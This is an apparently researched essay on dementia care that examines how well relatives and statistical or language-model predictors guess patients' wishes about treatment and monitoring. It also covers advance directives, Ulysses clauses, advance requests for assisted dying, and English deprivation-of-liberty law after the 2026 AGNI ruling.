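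In one large European study, *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer's Disease (QoL-AD)*, 1,330 people with dementia rated their quality of life at 33.2 on average, on a scale from 13 to 52, while their carers rated it at 29.8.

Neither rating is simply correct. Engel and colleagues cite interviews in which people with dementia compared themselves with their peers, whereas carers compared the person with their former self. A carer's low mood can lower their rating, and a person who is less aware of the illness may rate their life higher. The gap between the ratings does not directly prove adaptation, because it compares two people's views at one time. To test adaptation, researchers would have to ask people soon after diagnosis how good they expect life to be at each later stage, then ask them how good it is when they reach that stage.

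Still, relatives have reason to doubt their sense that someone "would have hated living like this". Misjudging how much a person enjoys their life could also distort a decision about monitoring. A daughter who underestimates how much her father enjoys his walks may think he loses little by giving them up.

### How often relatives guess right

Researchers cannot ask incapacitated patients what they would choose if they had capacity, so they ask competent patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical scenarios and have each patient's surrogate predict the answers separately. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 such studies. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the data covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to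 keep the patient alive. Surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time, and those chosen by patients were no more accurate than legally assigned next of kin.

Newer work on dementia gives a similar figure. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71% across studies with scenarios about dementia or cognitive impairment, with results from 33% to 100%. Most of these studies asked people to imagine having dementia. Harrison Dening, King and colleagues (2016), in *Advance Care Planning in Dementia*, instead interviewed 60 people with early dementia who still had capacity, and their family carers. According to Clayton's summary, the carers were right only 39% of the time on average. They did best on treatment in the person's current health (51%) and worst on terminal cancer (30%).

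One study in Clayton's review tested whether surrogates could predict if the person would want residential care, a question closer to daily life. Surrogates were right 62.5% of the time when the person had cognitive impairment and 79.5% of the time when the person did not.

Talking about the future in advance has not reliably helped surrogates predict what the patient would want. Shalowitz and colleagues found no significant benefit from earlier discussions. *I Wish I Knew* reports that such talks mainly make surrogates less likely to answer "don't know", so they may become more confident without becoming more accurate. But in two of the studies in Clayton's review, surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes predicted them better. In another, with only 14 pairs, every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those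 who only heard a description. It may help if both people picture the same situation.

#### Why 96% can be a poor score

Surrogates can predict a high percentage of patients' wishes correctly and still fail to recognise any patient whose wishes are unusual. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs of patients and surrogates on what the patient would want after a stroke. The table compares the surrogates with someone who knows nothing about the patient and always guesses the most common answer.

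| Choice offered | Surrogates right | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Clot removal or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
| Standard drug trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

The surrogates did worse than the guess every time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, shows this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest possible gain over chance. In the first scenario, observed agreement was 96.0% and chance alone would produce 95.1%, so kappa is (0.960 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

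Only five of the 200 patients refused the drug, and the surrogates identified one of them. If most residents of a care home would accept a bed sensor, relatives' predictions could likewise be highly accurate overall and still miss nearly everyone who would refuse it.

#### Whose preferences the errors reflect

Some errors come from surrogates' own attitudes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not fully set aside their own, and that surrogates' own feelings about risk could explain some of the inaccuracy. A study of 235 pairs in Clayton's review found that surrogates were less accurate when they and the patient disagreed about what life in the imagined condition would be like.

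Some relatives know what the person would want but don't intend to follow it. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. The same seems to be true of monitoring. In Berridge and Wetle's interviews, adult children liked the devices more than their mothers did, and one child said, "My mother would hate that, and I would love it." That child predicted the mother's view accurately, but nine of the ten children were also confident that they could persuade their mothers to accept the devices.

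### Predicting one person's choice from other people's

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model for patients who can no longer decide. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, background, health, attitudes and experience, and ask what treatment they would want in various scenarios. They would use the answers to train the model on which characteristics are associated with which choices. For a new patient, the model would give the probability that someone with the patient's characteristics would want the treatment.

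*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first version built with machine learning, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The researchers trained three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One used demographic data, another used information usually found in health records, and the third used richer information about personal preferences. In five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on four fifths of the people and tests it on the rest, the best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the people's own partners.

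The models' predictions were more accurate than the partners', which is a real achievement because partners are the people doctors would ask. But the models should also do better than guessing the most common answer for everyone. An accuracy of 70.6% would show that the model had learned a good deal about who wants resuscitation if 50% of the participants wanted it, but very little if 68% did.

### Language models as surrogates

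In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor, a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on a person's own emails, posts, medical records or interviews. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer their critics but acknowledge that they have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype. They draw hope from a study in which a model used interviews with people to predict their answers to other questions. Its predictions were about 85% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers two weeks later. That comparison is sensible because a model can't be expected to match a person's answers much better than the person does.

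Existing tests are easier than the task Earp and colleagues have in mind. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked 15 people, aged 41 to 68, to train it as their proxy. The participants entered their preferences and then considered five scenarios about resuscitation, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagree. The agent and the participants agreed 86.7% of the time. But the participants had just told the agent what mattered to them, whereas a surrogate for someone with dementia may have nothing more recent to go on than a conversation from ten years ago.

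Other researchers test whether a model can infer preferences from choices. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a set of 28 choices between two cancer treatments and asked it to predict 20 more. It was right 70.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Accuracy was 53% with five examples and 64% with ten. In a second experiment, on kidney transplants, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), accuracy was already 75.5% after one example and rose to 80.0% after five. General knowledge of what patients want from a kidney may explain most of that accuracy, because a single choice reveals little about an individual.

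Both experiments used synthetic patients, whose choices the researchers generated from real patients' survey responses. In the kidney experiment, a statistical model produced each choice from a set of fixed preferences. Real people choose less consistently, especially about something as unfamiliar as a radar sensor.

A language model should also predict a person's choices better than a much simpler program given the same information. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that showing language models 20 of a person's moral decisions improved their predictions of that person's other decisions little or not at all. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time when respondents had to choose one side, so the examples contained useful information that the language models did not use.

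GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones may do better. A more lasting difficulty is that a model can reproduce a group's overall answers without correctly predicting each member's. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) makes this point about "digital twins", models meant to imitate particular people, though it also notes that richer personal histories improve predictions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that language models reliably imitated some stages of people's thinking about healthcare but deviated systematically on the consequential decisions, which are the ones a surrogate has to make.

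### Objections to prediction by machine

Suppose 80% of retired men who like gardening would accept a tracker. Many critics would say that this doesn't give Mr Jenkins's carers a reason based on his own values to put one on him. Beatrice Marchegiani's *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) describes the worry that predicting a patient's preferences from demographics threatens autonomy, because decisions should reflect the patient's own values.

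The personalised predictor is meant to address this by using the patient's own words. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who also worked on the Swiss model, reply that respecting autonomy requires understanding a patient's reasoning, and that a fine-tuned model may still default to the majority view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues think knowing what a grandfather wants can help even without knowing why. They add that a model could provide evidence, such as an old email in which a man said he would never want to live unable to communicate.

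The email is the most useful part of that reply because his family can read it and judge whether he meant it, whereas they can't check a bare probability. But a language model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its prediction, so carers should trust the document rather than the model's explanation. If Mr Jenkins once wrote that he would hate to have people following him about, a search tool that finds what he wrote would help his daughter more than a simulation of him.

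A model trained on letters a person wrote before developing dementia can describe only who they were at the time. Earp and colleagues accept this because they aim to recover the preferences the person held when last autonomous. They also say that carers should ask about present attitudes, which may be clues to earlier ones or deserve consideration in their own right. For anyone who thinks present wishes should decide, even perfect predictions of earlier preferences would not settle what to do.

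They also suggest that a predictor could be more up to date than relatives, by including data from recent weeks or months. In dementia, however, those data may come from after the person began to lose capacity. A model trained on both periods might average a man's lifelong dislike of supervision with last month's pleasure in his "new watch", and describe a preference he never held. Someone has to choose a cut-off date for the data, and because the illness is gradual, that choice can determine which preference the model predicts.

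Models can stereotype people by group. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that digital twins matched average opinions on fairness but varied less than real people did, and that they linked conservatism to opposition to regulation more strongly than the participants did. A model trained on many claims that old people want safety above all could make the same kind of mistake about an 83-year-old who doesn't. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of predictors, but some feared that predictors would be biased against minority groups or that hospitals would use them to refuse expensive care.

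Relatives have prejudices too. The adult children Berridge and Wetle interviewed underestimated how well their mothers understood the devices. Developers can at least test a model's errors separately for older and younger people, and for those who refuse and those who accept, which would expose the bias but not remove it.

A woman who would have refused cameras because she valued her privacy might object just as strongly to a program reading her emails to predict that refusal. Earp and colleagues answer that people should give permission in advance, and that the program could run on a local computer without sending data elsewhere. If she never gave permission, they would let a surrogate consent for her or limit the program to what she had published. But letting a surrogate open her emails would seem to violate the privacy that the family is trying to respect.

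### What a test on monitoring would look like

A method that predicts resuscitation choices may not predict whether someone would wear a tag. Most people have heard of resuscitation, and it is a single decision, whereas a decision about monitoring depends on the device, the room, who sees the data and how long the monitoring lasts.

Researchers could recruit several hundred people with early dementia who still have capacity, each with a relative. Each person would answer about 20 questions, such as whether they would accept a wrist tag that shows staff where they are, or a bedroom camera that sends a picture only after a fall. The relative would predict their answers. Some questions would change one detail at a time, such as whether only nurses or also a daughter can see the data. The tool Let's Talk Tech could supply some of the questions, but relatives should make their predictions before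 using it, because Berridge reports that carers knew more about the person's preferences afterwards.

The study would then compare four predictors on the same questions: the relative, a statistical model built from other participants' answers, a simple model fitted to ten of the person's own answers, and a language model given those ten answers and any writing the person agreed to share. Each would have to be more accurate than always guessing the most common answer to each question. Participants would answer the questions again two weeks later to show how consistent their answers were.

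Total accuracy should not decide whether a relative or a program is the better guide to what a person would have wanted. Suppose 80 of 100 people would accept a sensor and 20 would refuse it. A program that always predicts acceptance is right 80% of the time but misses all 20 refusals. A relative who recognises 12 of the refusals, but wrongly predicts refusal for 16 of the people who would accept, is right 76% of the time. Compared with the program, the relative spares 12 people a sensor they would have refused but leaves 16 without one they would have accepted. The relative is therefore the better guide only for someone who thinks an unwanted sensor is more than a third worse than a missing one.

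The researchers could then follow the participants for several years and record how those who receive a device react to it. They should not use these reactions to mark the earlier predictions right or wrong, because a man may have been sure he would refuse a tracker and later enjoy wearing one. While participants still have capacity, the researchers can ask them what staff should do if that happens.

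## Can a person consent to monitoring, or refuse it, in advance?

People with early dementia can consent to future monitoring, or refuse it, in writing. Whether anyone later has to follow that instruction depends on where the person lives and what the instruction covers. Most laws on advance directives deal with medical treatment, and a location tag does not usually count as treatment.

### Refusing treatment and refusing a camera

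In England and Wales, sections 24 to 26 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* let adults with capacity refuse a specified treatment in case they later lose capacity. If the refusal is valid and fits the circumstances, it has the same effect as a refusal made at the time by a patient with capacity. Alzheimer's Society's *Advance decisions and dementia* notes exceptions for some treatment under the Mental Health Act 1983.

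These sections cover only treatment by someone providing health care. A heart monitor ordered by a hospital doctor might qualify, but a bedroom camera in a care home almost certainly does not. If a resident writes "no cameras", the home must consider this as evidence of his wishes when it judges his best interests, but his refusal does not bind it. He also cannot use these sections to demand a tracker, because they cover only refusals.

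Even an advance refusal of treatment is not always binding. A person can formally withdraw it only while they have capacity. It is also invalid if they have done anything else "clearly inconsistent" with it remaining their fixed decision, and this exception does not mention capacity. The refusal also does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person did not anticipate the present circumstances and would have decided differently if they had. Mr Jenkins's daughter would be making this kind of argument if she said he had never imagined getting lost so often.

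### Directives about daily life

Some laws let people give advance instructions about more than medical care. Under Ontario's Substitute Decisions Act 1992, people can appoint an attorney for personal care, whose powers can cover shelter, hygiene and safety. The attorney must follow any known instruction that the person gave while capable and that fits the circumstances. The person's current wishes matter mainly when there is no such instruction and the attorney has to judge best interests. The Act also bars attorneys from consenting to monitoring devices unless the devices are essential to prevent serious bodily harm or they allow the person greater freedom or enjoyment.

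German law gives present wishes more weight. Since 2023, a court-appointed guardian has had to follow the person's wishes, including those expressed before the appointment, unless it is apparent that the person no longer holds them. The guardian may depart from those wishes if following them would put the person in serious danger and the illness prevents the person from recognising the danger or acting on that knowledge.

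These two laws could lead to opposite outcomes for Mr Jenkins. If he had refused all trackers and now enjoyed his "new watch", an attorney in Ontario would have to refuse the watch for him. A German guardian would first have to ask whether his pleasure in it showed that he had given up his objection, which would be hard to argue if he thinks the watch only tells the time.

### Asking others to ignore a later objection

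A Ulysses clause asks other people to override an objection that the writer expects to make later. The name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can safely hear the Sirens, and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. Such clauses are best known from psychiatry, where someone with bipolar disorder may ask, while well, to be admitted to hospital during their next manic episode even if they refuse at the time.

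In Ontario, a person can include a clause in their power of attorney that authorises reasonable force to later take them somewhere for care and keep them there while they receive it. They must sign a statement that they understand the clause, and an assessor must confirm their capacity within 30 days. They can revoke the clause only if an assessor again finds them capable.

For someone with bipolar disorder, that last rule usually delays a change of mind until the episode is over, but for someone with advancing dementia it makes the clause permanent. The psychiatric patient probably knows from earlier episodes what to expect, and after each one can tell the staff whether they went too far and rewrite the clause. A person with dementia has no earlier episode to learn from and will never be able to review what the staff did. The restraint may also last much longer. Ulysses was tied up only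 until his ship had passed the Sirens, whereas someone with dementia may fight a monitoring bracelet every morning for the rest of their life.

A defender of these clauses can reply that, on Dworkin's theory, their authority comes from the writer's earlier decision, not from later gratitude. But because there is no chance of correction, it matters much more that the writer foresaw the struggle and said how far others should go.

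### Two laws on assisted death

Euthanasia is the hardest test of an earlier instruction, because nobody can undo a mistake. The Dutch Supreme Court considered such a case in April 2020, involving a woman whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel. Her doctor had sedated her secretly, but she still tried to get up during the injection, and her family held her while the doctor finished.

The court held that a doctor may act on a euthanasia request that a patient wrote before advanced dementia left them unable to express a will. The request must cover that situation, and the patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. The doctor may use other evidence to interpret the request and need not read it only literally. What the patient says or does can rule out euthanasia if it shows that their condition is not the one they described in the request. Under Dutch law, a patient's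 resistance is therefore evidence about their condition but does not automatically rule out euthanasia. Later that year, the Dutch committees that review euthanasia cases revised their code to let doctors sedate a patient beforehand if they expect agitation.

Quebec gives refusal more force. Since October 2024, people with an incurable illness that leads to incapacity have been able to request medical aid in dying in advance. Under the *Act respecting end-of-life care* (Québec Official Publisher, 2014), a professional helps them describe the signs of illness that will later count as their consent. A professional must be able to observe these signs, so "when I have lost my dignity" would be too vague. To receive that aid, the patient must later show the signs repeatedly, and two professionals must have reason to believe the patient is suffering unbearably.

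If the patient then refuses, the professional must respect the refusal, and the request lapses and is removed from the provincial register. Behaviour such as resistance to care does not automatically count as refusal, but the professional must rule out refusal and record the reasons. Magennis and Carlson (2026) explain in *Breaking down Bill C-41* that this lets professionals distinguish refusal from an ordinary reaction to a touch or a needle. Under this rule, a professional would have found it hard to dismiss Mrs Cornel's attempt to get up.

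In one respect, the law makes it easier for patients to refuse after they lose capacity than before. A capable patient needs a form and a professional's help to withdraw an advance request, but an incapable patient can end it by refusing at the bedside. Quebec applies the same principle to patients near death who make an ordinary request and then lose capacity. Their written consent lasts only 90 days, and any refusal still stops the procedure. Because patients can still refuse under both arrangements, neither is a Ulysses clause.

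Figures on how the law works in practice are limited. The Gentle Light's *Quebec's advance-request MAID program presents a complex example for other jurisdictions*, a summary on a news aggregator, reports more than 2,100 approved advance requests. Quebec's Commission sur les soins de fin de vie, which oversees end-of-life care, counted 6,268 people who received medical aid in dying in the year to March 2025, but that total covers every type of request. Neither figure measures how many people have died under an advance request or how often a refusal has stopped one.

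Some Quebec clinicians have hesitated to act on advance requests for medical assistance in dying (MAID) because Canada's Criminal Code still forbids doing so, according to *Annonce d'Ottawa sur l'aide médicale à mourir* (2026), a statement from the right-to-die association AQDMD. A federal bill introduced in October 2026 would remove that obstacle, but only in provinces that pass their own laws. Patients would still have to be suffering intolerably at the time, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026). Alberta has already passed a ban, Magennis and Carlson report in *Bill C-41 and Advance Requests for MAiD* (2026). The bill was still before Parliament on 17 November, when the government limited debate on it, Morrison reports in *Liberals limit debate on assisted dying bill as Conservatives call for changes*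 (2026).

Both laws require that the patient be suffering now, so a doctor cannot act on the document alone. A care home that relies on an old agreement to track someone should similarly have to show a present danger. Quebec also lets a patient refuse a lethal injection she once requested, but this is weaker evidence that a home must let Mr Jenkins refuse a bracelet he once agreed to. Going without the bracelet might put him in danger, while refusing the injection keeps the patient alive. Quebec's rule may therefore reflect caution about ending a life more than respect for present wishes.

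Quebec's procedure also helps address the risk that staff may never read what a resident wrote. Patients can name a trusted person to alert professionals, and professionals must check the register when they learn that a patient with such an illness has lost capacity. Magennis and Carlson warn that the federal bill contains neither safeguard, so some requests could go unnoticed. A resident's written refusal of cameras could easily go unnoticed in a care home's files too.

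### Planning with Let's Talk Tech

People need to know what monitoring devices do before they can write a useful instruction about them. Let's Talk Tech, Clara Berridge's web tool for people with early dementia, is meant to help. As Berridge and colleagues describe it, the person and a care partner first read or listen to a plain description of each device. They then see its main benefits and risks, and the person picks those that matter most before recording a choice. The tool also offers alternatives, so that refusing a device does not seem to mean refusing help. It ends with general questions, such as whether the person wants to be able to pause a device.

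In the pilot, the 29 pairs used the tool without a researcher present and answered questionnaires before and after. Berridge, Turner and Liu (2022) found in *Pilot Study of a Self-Administered Advance Planning Tool for Technology Use* that both partners reported understanding the devices significantly better afterwards, and that care partners also felt more prepared to make decisions. Care partners generally improved more than the people with dementia, whose understanding improved for only two of the four types of device.

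These results are encouraging but preliminary. The pilot reported in *Preliminary Efficacy of Let's Talk Tech* had no control group, and people who have just read about a device will probably say they understand it better. All but one of the pairs were couples, so the pilot shows little about adult children, who often like monitoring more than their parents do.

A larger trial began in February 2025. It randomly assigns participants to the tool or to usual care, according to Veeva's trial listing, *The Let's Talk Tech Tool to Support Decision Making About Technology Use*. MediFind's *Mechanistic Study of the Let's Talk Tech Dyadic Behavioral Intervention* gives a target of 240 participants and an expected finish in April 2026. Because the last survey comes three months after the first, the trial can test whether the tool improves understanding, but not whether carers follow the person's choices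 years later.

The pilot participants' answers can help anyone drafting a directive. In slides on the tool, Berridge (2024) reports that 27 of the 28 who answered wanted to know if a technology was monitoring them. Among all 29 participants, 25 wanted to be able to pause a device for privacy, 21 wanted to be asked again in case their feelings changed, and 26 wanted to stop using a technology if it made them uncomfortable. The last result suggests that few would sign a Ulysses clause, though participants were not told whether to assume they would still have capacity when they became uncomfortable.

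### A sample clause on monitoring

Suppose Mr Jenkins had written the following soon after his diagnosis.

> If I have twice been hurt or lost because nobody knew where I was, staff may use a tag to find me, but not just to save time. The tag may show where I am now, and staff must delete the record after 24 hours. I refuse cameras and microphones in my bedroom and bathroom. Only staff on duty may see my location, but they may tell my daughter if I am missing. Nobody may give the data to researchers or companies. My friend Ruth, who does not work for the home, must have a copy of this statement. She and the staff must go through it with me after one month, then every three months, and before any change of device. Staff must stop using the tag if I say no, push it away or take it off on three separate days within two weeks, after they have explained it and tried another strap. They may offer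 it again at the next review, but they may never hide it from me or hold me still to put it on. If I seem happy with something I refuse here, staff may treat that as permission only if I can say roughly what it does.

This clause would have settled most of the published case before Mr Jenkins resisted. The home wanted to find him faster and share data with researchers, and the clause rules out both reasons. If he had twice been hurt, staff could have tried the tag, but they could not have moved it to his ankle to make it less noticeable. The clause also covers a bedroom camera that he never notices, because Ruth has a copy and can object for him.

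The definition of refusal works less well. A man who pulls the tag off every Monday never does so on three days within two weeks, so staff could keep putting it back on. Another man, who had worn his tag contentedly for months, might pull it off on three bad days during an infection and then go without it, possibly until the next review. Someone who takes it off for privacy in the bathroom may only want to pause the monitoring, as most of the pilot participants wished to, but staff would count this as refusal. A different number of days would only change which of these people the clause fails.

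The clause can also fail to cover new devices. It does not forbid the home from fitting radar to his bedroom ceiling, since radar is neither a camera nor a microphone. He could have refused "anything that records me in my bedroom", but that would also exclude a simple fall detector he might have welcomed. Ruth would have to infer what he meant from a sentence he wrote before he had heard of radar. The rule on later refusal would also give him little protection from a sensor he cannot push away.

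In England the clause would still be only evidence of his wishes, except for any part that refused medical treatment. When he moved in, the home could promise to follow the clause, but someone would have to hold it to that promise. If Ruth died or stopped visiting, staff might forget about the clause.

The clause also makes no exception for a dangerous escape. If he refuses the tag on three days in January, staff put it away. If he gets out a week later and nearly freezes, staff must still wait until the next review before offering it again. His daughter may say, perhaps rightly, that he never foresaw this. He could have added a line telling staff to put the tag back on after any such escape, but if he fought it, they would have to choose between following that line and obeying his ban on holding him still.

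## How courts and regulators weigh present wishes against protection

If Mr Jenkins lived in England, his care home could overrule his clause about tags and cameras. The Mental Capacity Act governs every decision that other people make for him, including what he wears on his wrist. Human rights law adds an outside check, but only if his care amounts to a deprivation of liberty. In June 2026 the UK Supreme Court changed what that phrase means, and whether a resident gets the outside check now depends largely on their present wishes.

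### The best-interests checklist

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 protects a person's unwise decisions only while they have capacity. Nobody may treat someone as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise, so the English deputy manager was right to leave the pressure mat off after his resident had fallen. Staff can still treat an unwise decision as a reason to assess capacity. If a woman walks into the snow in her slippers, they can check whether she understands the danger of the cold, but they may not conclude from the walk alone that she doesn't.

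Once a person lacks capacity for a decision, whoever makes it must act in the person's best interests. The Act gives a checklist instead of defining best interests. The decision-maker must consider whether the person may regain capacity, help them take part in the decision, and consult relatives, carers and anyone the person has named. The decision-maker must also consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, especially any they wrote down while they had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would influence their decision if they had capacity. Before acting, the decision-maker must consider whether a less restrictive option would work.

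The checklist does not rank these items, and judges have given great weight to present wishes in some cases and to past ones in others. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a 73-year-old man with a severe mental illness refused an amputation that doctors thought he needed to survive. He lacked capacity, but the judge met him and declined to authorise the operation. In *Briggs v Briggs* (2016), a judge let doctors stop feeding a man in a minimally conscious state because he was satisfied that the man would have refused to live that way. Neither judge had to choose between conflicting past and present wishes.

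For someone who resists wearing a bracelet, the Act's rule on restraint may matter more than the checklist. Staff restrain a person if they use or threaten force to do something the person resists. The Act protects them from liability only if they reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and the restraint is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Holding Mr Jenkins's arm to fasten a tag would be restraint, and saving time on the medication round would not justify it. Slipping the tag onto his ankle after he had calmed down involved no force, so the staff would only have to show that it was in his best interests.

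The home itself decides whether it is following all these rules, and nobody else has to check unless a relative complains or someone goes to court.

### Cheshire West and the ruling that replaced it

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets states confine people with dementia but requires a lawful procedure and quick access to a court. English care homes and hospitals use the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. Walker (2026) explains in *Rule of law* that these safeguards provide two independent assessors, a representative for the person, and a route to the Court of Protection, which hears cases about people who lack capacity.

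In *Cheshire West* (2014), a majority of the Supreme Court adopted a simple "acid test" for who should get these safeguards, based on whether the person was under continuous supervision and control and was not free to leave. The safeguards applied to people who met this test and lacked the capacity to agree to the arrangements. Local Government Lawyer's *The Supreme Court's ruling in AGNI* notes that it did not matter whether the person complied or how normal the placement was. A young woman known as MIG counted as deprived of her liberty even though she was happy in her family placement.

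England had 13,000 cases in 2013–14 and about ten times as many the next year. Councils received 364,900 applications in 2024–25, according to government figures that Walker cites, and struggled to keep up.

The Supreme Court ended the acid test in a case from Northern Ireland, [2026] UKSC 16, known as *AGNI*. The health minister there wanted a new code of practice under which people without capacity could consent to confinement by showing that they were content with it. The Attorney General for Northern Ireland asked the court whether this would breach Article 5. On 2 June 2026 seven judges unanimously held that it would not, and they also overruled *Cheshire West*. The judgment took effect at once, as the English care regulator reminded providers (CQC, 2026).

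Assessors must now look at the person's whole situation, and no single factor is decisive. They still consider supervision and freedom to leave, along with the type and duration of the restrictions, how staff carry them out, how they affect the person, how isolated the person is, and how close the setting is to ordinary life. The judges' clearest example of a deprivation of liberty is a prisoner in a cell. When someone's situation is far from that, assessors also consider the purpose of the restrictions, and a caring or protective purpose weighs against a finding of confinement.

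The change is large for dementia care. In *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) report that the judges cited locking a care home's doors to stop residents from wandering into the street as an example of a "fairly limited" restriction. Under the acid test, locked doors were usually enough to establish that a resident was not free to leave.

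If the arrangements amount to confinement, the assessor has to ask whether the person has validly consented to it. Article 5 and its safeguards do not apply to someone who has consented.

### Why the judges changed the test

The UK Supreme Court's summary of its judgment in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) lists six errors in *Cheshire West*. Several concern the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which has always weighed many factors and never adopted an acid test. Peter Bartlett, a professor of mental health law whom Walker interviewed, doubts that the Strasbourg court can give as much guidance as the judges expected, because care and legal systems differ so much between European countries.

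Another of the six concerns people whose own condition keeps them where they are. In the judges' view, nobody is stopping a person who can neither leave nor form any wish to leave. They gave the example of someone with dementia so severe that they cannot express any view, even by gesture. According to Kelly and colleagues, the judges also relied on the practical difficulties and unjust costs that the acid test had caused.

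The judges' best argument is about people who can still show what they want. The acid test gave the same result for a woman who loved her care home and one who hammered on its front door, if both lacked capacity. The judges thought it arbitrary to disregard everyone's views because some people cannot communicate theirs, and noted that the assessments themselves intrude on private life. Anyone who thinks carers should take present wishes seriously has reason to agree.

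### What counts as consent or objection

Valid consent in this sense requires much less than capacity. Under paragraph 53 of the judgment, reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, people must be conscious of their surroundings, have a basic understanding of how they live and show that they accept it. Lester Aldridge's *DoLS changes 2026*, a law firm's guide for care providers, concludes that a resident with dementia may be able to consent to a care home placement in this way.

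Kelly and colleagues quote the judges as saying that such a person's attitude has "usually decisive weight". Acceptance normally means there is no deprivation of liberty, while an objection normally means there is one if the circumstances amount to detention. The judges observed that overruling someone's objections causes distress and can end in physical force, which makes confinement more likely.

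Silence is harder to interpret. A resident of a secure home may consent tacitly by not objecting if they understand their situation and have a realistic opportunity to object. However, Mishcon de Reya's *Beyond capacity* quotes the judges' warning that mere compliance "may carry little weight", and it carries less if the person is taking sedatives that could suppress an objection. Nobody may infer consent where there is serious doubt about what the person feels.

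Governments have started turning this into instructions for staff. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), as first published on 15 June, lists trying to leave, refusing care and pushing staff away as possible objections. Assessors should also consider what the person said or did in the past. If someone wavers between contentment and objection, the home should refer the case to the local authority. In Northern Ireland, the Department of Health's *Interim Guidance for Practitioners in relation to Deprivation of Liberty* (2026) requires "genuine contentment" and a fresh review whenever the person's behaviour changes. That is sensible for dementia, because a resident who is happy at first may be frightened months later.

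The rule on serious doubt gives people limited protection. It prevents an assessor from inferring consent, but consent matters only if the person is confined. Even if nobody can tell what a resident feels, an assessor may still decide that, because the building is homely and the purpose is caring, the locked doors do not amount to confinement.

### Residents who do not protest

The case summary *Re AR (Whether restrictions amount to a deprivation of liberty)* lists the restrictions on AR, a 25-year-old autistic man with a learning disability: one-to-one support day and night, two members of staff for every outing, locked doors, a locked garden gate and window restrictors. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) reports that Judge Burrows found that AR was not confined, partly because AR would need close supervision wherever he lived. The judge also warned that comparing placements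 with a prison cell could make highly restrictive care look acceptable because it has no bars on the windows.

BW, a young autistic woman, has much more freedom. She lives in her own flat, holds the key, can keep staff out and may go to agreed places alone. Her council argued that after *AGNI* she was no longer deprived of her liberty. But *Contesting deprivation of liberty post-AGNI* (Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection, 2026) reports that Judge Hilder thought she clearly still was, because BW was objecting "as loudly and frequently as her condition enables her to do".

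Neither AR nor BW has dementia, and they differ in other ways besides how much they object. Still, another judge who compared the early cases placed AR among those with neither clear objection nor clear consent, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (2026). BW cannot speak in most situations but writes fluently and at length, while a person with advanced dementia may be unable to speak or write.

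The charities Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society had argued in court for keeping *Cheshire West*. They warn in the National Autistic Society's *'The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation'* (2026) that the law may now treat passivity as consent and that abuse will be easier to miss. Their barrister, Oliver Lewis, told Walker that people may also seem to agree because they depend on their carers and are afraid to say what they want.

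The judges said that restraint, medication and seclusion together could deprive people of their liberty even in their own homes. So the charities overstate their case when they give the example of an older person with advanced dementia whose carers restrain and sedate them at home with no external checks.

The criticism is stronger when it concerns who will notice that a resident objects. Under the acid test, an assessor was supposed to come whether or not the resident complained, and might recognise an objection that staff had been treating as a symptom. Now staff may have to recognise the objection before they call anyone in. If they think Mr Jenkins turns away from the bracelet because dementia makes him difficult, they may never call anyone.

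The judges answered that regular reviews, though useful, do not justify stretching the definition of deprivation of liberty, and that people in care have other protections. This is hard to fault as legal interpretation, but it leaves quiet residents without a guaranteed visitor, and only Parliament can give them one on some other basis.

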